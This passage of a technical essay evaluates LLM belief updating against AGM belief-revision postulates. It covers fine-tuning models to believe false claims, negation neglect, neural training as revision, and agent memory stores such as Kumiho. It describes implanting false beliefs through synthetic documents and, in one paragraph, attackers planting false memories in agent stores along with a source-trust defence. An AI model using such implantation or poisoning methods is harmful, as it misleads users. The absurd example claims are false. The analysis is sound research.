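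The fine-tuned models were less reliable when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether this model satisfies Success depends on which task the tester uses.

Slocum and colleagues addressed the problem of unknown consequences by writing many of them down. Each claim came with several paragraphs describing a world where it was true, which could specify, for instance, whether the new law of gravity changes the length of the year. In AGM terms, the input becomes a long conjunction. If the model then believes one of the listed consequences, it may have accepted it as part of the input rather than inferred it.

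Fine-tuning can also change beliefs far from the subject of the documents. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. A tester who asked only about the fact and its consequences would miss this.

Their alternative is to train one model on documents about thousands of different facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. Putting a new fact in the tag then has about the same effect as fine-tuning on that fact. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B acted on a tagged fact without citing the tag 9% of the time, compared with 86% after training on 10,000 facts. Under argument, the trained model gave up tagged facts more easily than models gave up fine-tuned ones. The method would still suit an AGM test,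 because the tester could compare many inputs without training a new model for each.

Another common fault is revising too much. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) taught seven models to label multiples of 2 and 5 as positive and multiples of 3 as negative, leaving out multiples of 4. The models generally labeled those positive too. Park and Choi then taught them that multiples of 4 are negative, while repeating examples of the old groups. Most models learned the exception but became less accurate on the other even numbers. They lost less accuracy on multiples of 5, which had the same label but no connection with the exception. The same pattern appeared when the examples were in the prompt, so changing the weights is not the only cause. AGM alone would permit giving up the old label for the other even numbers, but the repeated examples still supported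 it.

### Training on text that says it is false

cdr.cz's *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež*, a Czech news article, reports a 2026 study of what the researchers call negation neglect. They used absurd claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated thousands of realistic articles and posts around them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 on these texts.

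Training on documents that asserted six false claims, including one that Ed Sheeran had won a race, raised the Qwen model's average rate of belief in them from 2.5% to 92.4%. When the documents explicitly warned that the claims were false, the average was still 88.6%. Placing the warning at the top or beside particular sentences made no difference, and repeating it or labelling the text as fiction did not help. A correction naming the real winner, Noah Lyles, still left average belief at 39.9%. Belief fell steeply only when the denial was part of the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win".

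Let A be "Sheeran won". A person who reads a story marked as false learns ¬A, if anything. If ¬A is the input, the models violate Success most of the time. But training rewards the model for predicting text. Many words in a long story about Sheeran's victory are easier to predict if he won, while the warning adds only a little more text to predict. The model can learn to produce both the story and the warning without applying the warning to the story. If so, the input was closer to A, and the models accepted it. When the denial is inside each sentence, the text to be predicted is itself ¬A, so the model receives the intended input.

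The tester cannot use the postulates to choose between these readings, because K\*A is defined only once A has been identified. If the tester takes A to be the sentence the trainer intended, Success measures how well the training method conveys that sentence. If the tester instead takes A to be whatever the model came to believe, the model satisfies Success automatically.

Extensionality is more informative here. "It is false that Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" deny the same thing, yet models trained on the two kinds of text ended up with different beliefs. One could reply, as with Rott's hiring example, that the documents labelling the story false also convey that somebody told it. That explains why a model might remember the story, but it is no reason for the model to believe the story.

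Some labels may work better than others. In separate, informal fine-tuning experiments, LessWrong forum user gabeorosan also found that models mostly ignored a plain denial, but belief fell significantly when the label attributed the text to a known fiction author or had a credible expert reject the claim. A tester using fine-tuning as the input should first check, on unrelated claims, that the model treats a denial in the chosen format as a denial.

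### Neural network training as a series of revisions

Aravanis instead works out the input sentences from the network's states before and after each training step. The theory covers networks with binary inputs and an output that a threshold converts to 0 or 1. If each input stands for a basic sentence, each pattern of inputs is a possible world. The network's belief set K then contains the sentences true in every world for which the network outputs 1. In one example, a network learned to detect whether at least two of three inputs were on. At first it output 1 for all eight patterns, so its belief set contained only logical truths. By the end of training, it output 1 only for the four patterns with at least two inputs on.

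An earlier result, which Aravanis restates, says that for any single update from K₁ to K₂ there are sentences φ₁ and φ₂ such that

K₂ = (K₁ \* φ₁) ÷ φ₂

Both operations here are of the forgetful kind, which treats all worlds outside K as tied. Suppose the inputs are p and q, and an update changes the worlds where the network outputs 1 from w1 and w2 to w2 and w3. Let φ₁ be true only in w2, and φ₂ false only in w3. Revising by φ₁ leaves only w2, and contracting by φ₂ then adds w3. The same method can turn any belief set into any other. If the two sets share no worlds, φ₁ is true in exactly the new worlds and the contraction changes nothing. The equation would therefore hold even if somebody replaced the network's weights at random, so it doesn't constrain the network.

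Aravanis's new theorem covers the whole of training, with the extra condition that, for any three states in chronological order, the second disagrees with the third only on patterns where the first also disagrees with the third. Since the output is always 0 or 1, this means that the network's answer to each pattern changes at most once. Under this condition, one revision operator and one contraction operator can account for the entire sequence, with two suitable sentences for each step. The revision operator satisfies the Darwiche and Pearl postulates, and the contraction operator satisfies their counterparts for contraction.

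The proof uses lexicographic revision and starts with all the worlds outside K₁ tied. Under the condition, each world that enters the belief set's worlds does so for the first time. The worlds that enter at the same step are therefore still tied, so a single operation can admit them together.

This theorem excludes only what breaks its condition, and anyone could check that condition without belief revision theory by looking for answers that change back. Aravanis says that the design of these networks does not guarantee the condition, but reports that it held in two examples, the three-input network and a network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images. The second network has 100 inputs and so about 10³⁰ possible patterns, far too many to check one by one. Breaking the condition would not show that a network is irrational, because Aravanis does not rule out that other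 operators would fit it.

Both theorems therefore redescribe training more than they constrain it, mainly because they allow φ₁ and φ₂ to be chosen after the update. To test a network's consistency, a tester would have to derive these sentences from the training labels before the update. The tester could then train copies of one network on different labels and check whether a single ordering fits all the results. Aravanis leaves the exact relation between the training data and the two sentences to further study.

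## Agents that keep an explicit store of beliefs

Some agents keep a written memory outside the model, as notes, database rows or a graph. A tester can compare this memory before and after a change without having to work out which sentence a training example expressed. The stored sentences are closer to a belief base, a finite list of sentences that need not contain its own consequences, than to a belief set. They are not a belief set because the memory doesn't list everything that follows from them. Some of the AGM postulates have to change before they apply to a belief base.

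### What a list of sentences adds

Suppose one agent stores p, "the server is running", and q, "the backup succeeded". Another stores p and "the server is running if and only if the backup succeeded". Each list implies everything on the other, so the two agents have the same belief set. Both then learn that p was false all along, delete it and add ¬p. The first still believes that the backup succeeded, while the second concludes that it failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same example with two people predicting how a member of parliament will vote. The original theory represents the difference between such agents by ranking possible worlds differently for each. A belief base records part of that difference explicitly, so a tester can read it.

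A base also records which beliefs depend on others. If an agent stores only "the log reports success" and "if the log reports success, the backup succeeded", deleting the first sentence also removes the belief that the backup succeeded. There are also many inconsistent bases, but only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence. An agent can therefore add a conflicting report to its memory first and decide afterwards what to delete.

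### Recovery and its replacements

AGM has separate postulates for contraction. The most disputed is Recovery, under which an agent that gives up A and then accepts it again gets back everything it lost:

K ⊆ (K÷A) + A

The recovery postulate is meant to prevent needless loss of beliefs. Without it, an agent could give up any one belief by forgetting everything except logical truths and still satisfy the other five basic postulates for contraction.

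Partial meet contraction satisfies Recovery because, for every belief X in a belief set K, K also contains "if A, then X". Adding these conditionals to a set of sentences that does not imply A never makes it imply A, so every largest subset of K that does not imply A contains all of them. When A is added back, each X follows from A and its conditional.

Recovery can restore too much. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child. When they later learn from a reliable source that she did have a child, Recovery restores the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter. In another example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, then gives up the belief that he is a criminal. If they later learn that he is a shoplifter, which implies that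 he is a criminal, Recovery restores the belief that he is a mass murderer.

A belief base avoids this. If it lists "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter" as separate sentences, giving up "Cleopatra had a child" deletes both, and no conditional remains to bring them back. But a base still needs protection against needless losses, for which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed two postulates. Let M be the base and X a sentence that the agent deletes from M when it gives up A.

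- Core-Retainment: M has some subset N that does not imply A, but does imply A once X is added.
- Relevance: the same, except that N must also include everything the agent kept.

Suppose an agent's memory stores "the log reports success", "the disk holds a fresh copy", and a rule that either of these means the backup succeeded. The agent then has to give up "the backup succeeded", and deleting the rule is enough. If it deletes both the rule and the log entry, it satisfies Core-Retainment, because the two together imply that the backup succeeded and neither does alone. But it violates Relevance, which requires that some set of stored sentences, including everything the agent kept, implies that the backup succeeded only once the log entry is added. Such a set would need the rule for the log entry to make a difference, but the rule and the disk sentence, which the agent kept, already imply that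 the backup succeeded.

For belief sets, Core-Retainment implies Recovery given the other basic postulates, although it looks much weaker. For bases it does not, so a memory can violate Recovery and still satisfy Core-Retainment, which rules out needless losses. By a representation theorem, a contraction of a base is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies Relevance, Success (the remaining sentences do not imply A), Inclusion (nothing new appears), and Uniformity (if the subsets of M that imply A are the same ones that imply B, giving up A has the same result as giving up B).

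### Kumiho's records and tags

Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to build into real agents. In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, Park (2026) claims that Kumiho, a commercial memory for AI agents, implements the theory. The company that sells Kumiho published the paper.

Kumiho stores information under named items, such as a client's colour preference. Each item has a series of unalterable records called revisions. Movable tags, such as "current", point to revisions, and the belief base is the contents of all tagged revisions. To revise a belief, Kumiho writes a new revision, links it to the one it replaces, and moves the tag to it. To give up a belief A, it removes the tag from every revision that contains A, or marks the whole item as deprecated so that searches skip it.

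Kumiho logs every movement of a tag, so a tester can see exactly what the base contained at any earlier time and return it to that state by moving the tags back.

Park claims to prove that revision satisfies Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality, and that contraction satisfies Relevance and Core-Retainment. In the proofs, each stored fact is a triple of item, field and value, and any two different triples are logically independent. Three of the seven proofs fail under these definitions.

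Suppose one record contains both "the server is running" and "the backup succeeded". To give up the first, Kumiho removes the record's tag, and the second disappears as well. Core-Retainment then requires some set of stored facts that does not imply that the server is running, but does once "the backup succeeded" is added. No such set exists, because the facts are independent. Park concedes in the proof that restoring the second fact does not imply the first, but argues that the loss is still connected to the first fact because the two shared a record. That is a fact about storage, whereas the postulate asks about logical consequence. Relevance fails for the same reason. (The paper's version of Relevance also leaves out the requirement that N include everything the agent kept, which makes it the same as Core-Retainment.)

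Storing one fact per record, which Kumiho allows, would repair both proofs. By default, though, a record has a summary, topics and keywords, each of which counts as a fact. The repair would also remove the paper's argument against Recovery. In Park's example, a record holds three facts, and giving up one and then adding it back does not restore the other two. With one fact per record, adding the fact back restores everything.

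The paper's main example shows the problem with Vacuity. A client who preferred warm tones now prefers cool ones, so Kumiho moves the tag and "warm tones" leaves the base. But the proof of Consistency relies on the assumption that two different triples can't contradict each other. On that assumption, the new preference is compatible with the old one, so Vacuity requires the base to keep both. Park checks the example against Success, Consistency and Inclusion, but not Vacuity. In a similar case from the deployed system, where a user's favourite colour changes from blue to black, Park says that Vacuity does not apply because the two beliefs contradict each other, which is incompatible with the assumption used to prove Consistency.

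One remedy is to add a rule that each field has only one value at a time. Park lists "at most one active preference per topic" among the things Kumiho's logic cannot express, and expects problems with richer logics because description logics, which many formal ontologies use, have been proved unable to satisfy AGM. That seems too pessimistic for this rule, since propositional logic can express it with sentences such as "not both warm and cool". With the rule added, the proof of Consistency would have to deal with conflicts between items, for example if two items record the same client's taste.

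Another remedy is to pair each sentence with the time it is about, a proposal by Katsuno and Mendelzon that the encyclopedia describes. The client's taste changed, so the new information reports a change in the world rather than correcting a mistake. With dates attached, "warm in January" and "cool in March" are compatible, and Vacuity is right to require both. Kumiho's full history contains both, but its belief base does not.

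| Postulate | Park's position | What follows from the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | proved | holds |
| Inclusion | proved | holds if the new record adds only the new fact |
| Vacuity | proved | fails when a new value replaces an old one |
| Consistency | proved | holds for single facts, because no two can conflict |
| Extensionality | proved | holds for single facts, because only identical ones are equivalent |
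| Relevance and Core-Retainment | proved | fail when facts share a record |
| Recovery | rejected | fails only when facts share a record |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | open | open |

The proof of Extensionality is sound but shows little, because Park excludes the step in which a language model turns a conversation into triples. Most errors caused by differences in wording would occur in that step. For example, the model may store the same preference under two different names on two different days.

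Contraction has a further gap, because Kumiho searches only for records that contain A itself. If it holds one record that the log is clean and another that a clean log means the backup succeeded, contracting by "the backup succeeded" removes neither, and a model that reads both can infer the conclusion again. Park chose this design to avoid the computation that logical inference would require.

Superexpansion and Subexpansion would require a single ordering behind all of Kumiho's revisions. Park considers ranking beliefs by how recent they are, by how many other beliefs depend on them, or by a confidence score, but finds none clearly right for every kind of belief. Without such an ordering, Kumiho is not guaranteed to pass the cycle test.

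### What 49 passes show

Park also ran an automated suite of 49 scenarios covering the seven postulates, including long chains of dependencies and ten rapid revisions of one item. Kumiho passed them all. Simple cases break three of the postulates as the paper defines them, so the suite must either omit those cases or check for something weaker. The passes are evidence that the software does what its designer intended in those scenarios. They cannot reveal a mistake in how the designer interpreted a postulate, because that interpretation also determines what counts as a pass.

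Generating every small case from the definition is safer. Three independent facts can be distributed among records in five ways, and any one of the three can be given up, which makes 15 cases. Nine of them break Relevance, so even this small test would have found the fault. Someone other than the developer should also write the checks. The claim of compliance has already spread to *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026), a paper on how agents learn from experience, which cites Kumiho as showing that AGM's guarantees are feasible in practice.

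### From the store to the agent

Even a store that satisfied every postulate would not make the agent's beliefs consistent, because a language model still has to read and use the records. *Operative Contexts* similarly distinguishes an agent's stored memory from the information that guides its behaviour.

Kumiho's favourite-colour case shows that an agent can receive inconsistent records even when its belief base is consistent. After the change, the base contained only "black", but a search for "favorite color" returned both records and gave the outdated one the higher score, 4.70 against 3.27. Kumiho relies on an instruction in the agent's prompt to prefer the newer record.

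Park measured both retrieval and answering on LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark of 401 questions that depend on something a person said weeks or months earlier. Kumiho retrieved at least one relevant memory for 395 of them (98.5%), and the agent answered 374 correctly (93.3%). In the other 21 of those 395 cases, the answering model ignored the record or invented details around it. For example, when a question mentioned new desserts, Kumiho retrieved a record that a woman had given up sugar, but the model made up a recipe for dairy-free ice cream. The paper's abstract attributes all the failures to invention, but in six of the 27, Kumiho retrieved nothing relevant. When the LoCoMo-Plus team repeated the test, accuracy was in the mid-80s.

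Replacing the answering model, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4o raised accuracy from about 88% to 93.3% without any change to the memory. A tester can likewise locate a fault by changing the model while keeping the store fixed, or by giving the model a hand-corrected store.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave two models numbered statements, told them that later statements replace earlier ones, and asked 74 questions about facts that had changed. Each question came with four statements.

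| Statements supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| the new fact and three unrelated ones | 100% | 100% |
| the new fact, the old fact and two unrelated ones | 44.6% | 87.8% |

All 50 additional errors repeated the old fact. If the numbered statements are the agent's input, it has violated the Success postulate, even though it was given the new fact. The models are small, and the old facts were often true in the real world while the new ones were invented, so some of the errors may come from what the models learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest testing the models on unfamiliar subjects to separate the two explanations.

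Conflicts are harder to handle when the new information does not mention the old. *STALE*, a benchmark by Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), has 400 such cases. In one, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. No two stored sentences logically contradict each other, so checking the store alone would find nothing wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing systems, with 55.2% overall. On the simpler conflicts, it recognised an outdated belief 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% when the question assumed the belief was still true, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan.

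Chao and colleagues also tested five memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. The systems scored between 5.1% and 17.8%, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the conversation directly. The best system, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence for about three quarters of the direct questions but got more than half of those wrong. When LightMem found an old entry affected by new evidence, it classified the entry as needing an update only 3.3% of the time. A prototype that looks for affected entries when it writes to memory, and marks them as outdated, scored 68.0%.

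Many memory benchmarks would miss these faults because they rarely include conflicting information. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. On part of LoCoMo, an older benchmark of long conversations, it did no better than a memory that keeps only the latest value. On a test with contradictory reports, it estimated each report's reliability from words that express certainty or doubt, and scored 100 while the simpler memory scored 67. Scores also depend on how answers are marked. On the full LoCoMo benchmark, the same answers scored 60 when a lenient language model marked them and 32 on strict word overlap.

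A store that records every message it receives satisfies Success, and an attacker can exploit this by planting false memories. Singh found that judging a message by its wording is a poor defence, since a confidently phrased falsehood received a reliability score of 0.96. When that score was limited by the level of trust assigned to the source, a flood of false messages had a 0% success rate, while it succeeded every time against simpler memories. This amounts to credibility-limited revision, and it works only if the memory can trace each message to its original source.

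### Other conditions for a good memory

*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) proposes six conditions for a correct memory, most of which have no counterpart in AGM.

| Condition | Relation to the postulates |
|---|---|
| A query returns the latest value unless it asks for history. | Success, applied to what the agent reads |
| No change to the memory makes it return an outdated value as current. | Success and Consistency, applied in the same way |
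| A change to one fact triggers a check of the facts that depend on it. | none |
| The memory keeps a record of where each fact came from. | none |
| The active memory stays within a size limit. | can conflict with Vacuity |
| Reading a fact makes the memory less likely to archive it. | none, because in AGM a question changes nothing |

If the active memory is the belief base, its size limit conflicts with Vacuity. When the memory is full, an agent that receives a compatible new fact has to archive an old one, even though nothing has cast doubt on the old fact. Every question also alters the store, which is another reason to put each question to a fresh copy.

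Kumiho meets the third condition only in part. When the client's colour preference changes, Kumiho can identify the earth-tone palette as a decision that depended on the old preference, but the palette stays in the base until the agent revises or removes it.

Orogat and Mansour argue that no memory built from operations on single records (create, read, update and delete) can satisfy all six conditions, whatever database it uses, but they call their arguments structural claims, not theorems. Much of their case depends on the last condition, since any memory that reading leaves unchanged fails it by definition. A program could avoid this by reading a record and updating a counter in one step. Their own prototype runs on an existing graph database, so the argument seems to be about where a system should enforce these conditions, and gives little reason to think that a program built on records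 can't meet them.

Language models can also damage a memory while updating it. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They had the model write general lessons from the correct solutions and rewrite them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved just over half of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. More recent models that managed their own memories improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps.

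Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting often removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. Suppose an agent has stored the rule "if the backup fails and the disk is full, delete old logs", and a rewrite shortens it to "if the backup fails, delete old logs". The new rule does not follow from the old one, so the rewrite breaks Inclusion unless something else the agent learned supports the new rule. If the rewrite also drops a useful detail that the new information did not contradict, it breaks Vacuity. Agents that could keep their original records and choose when to summarise them solved about twice as many puzzles as agents that had to summarise every time.

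Kumiho can lose facts from its current records even though it keeps the old ones. To change one fact in a record that contains three, the agent has to write a new record and copy the other two facts into it. If the model leaves one out, the belief base loses it, although the history still contains it. A tester can catch this by comparing each new record with the one it replaced and checking whether the new information explains every difference.
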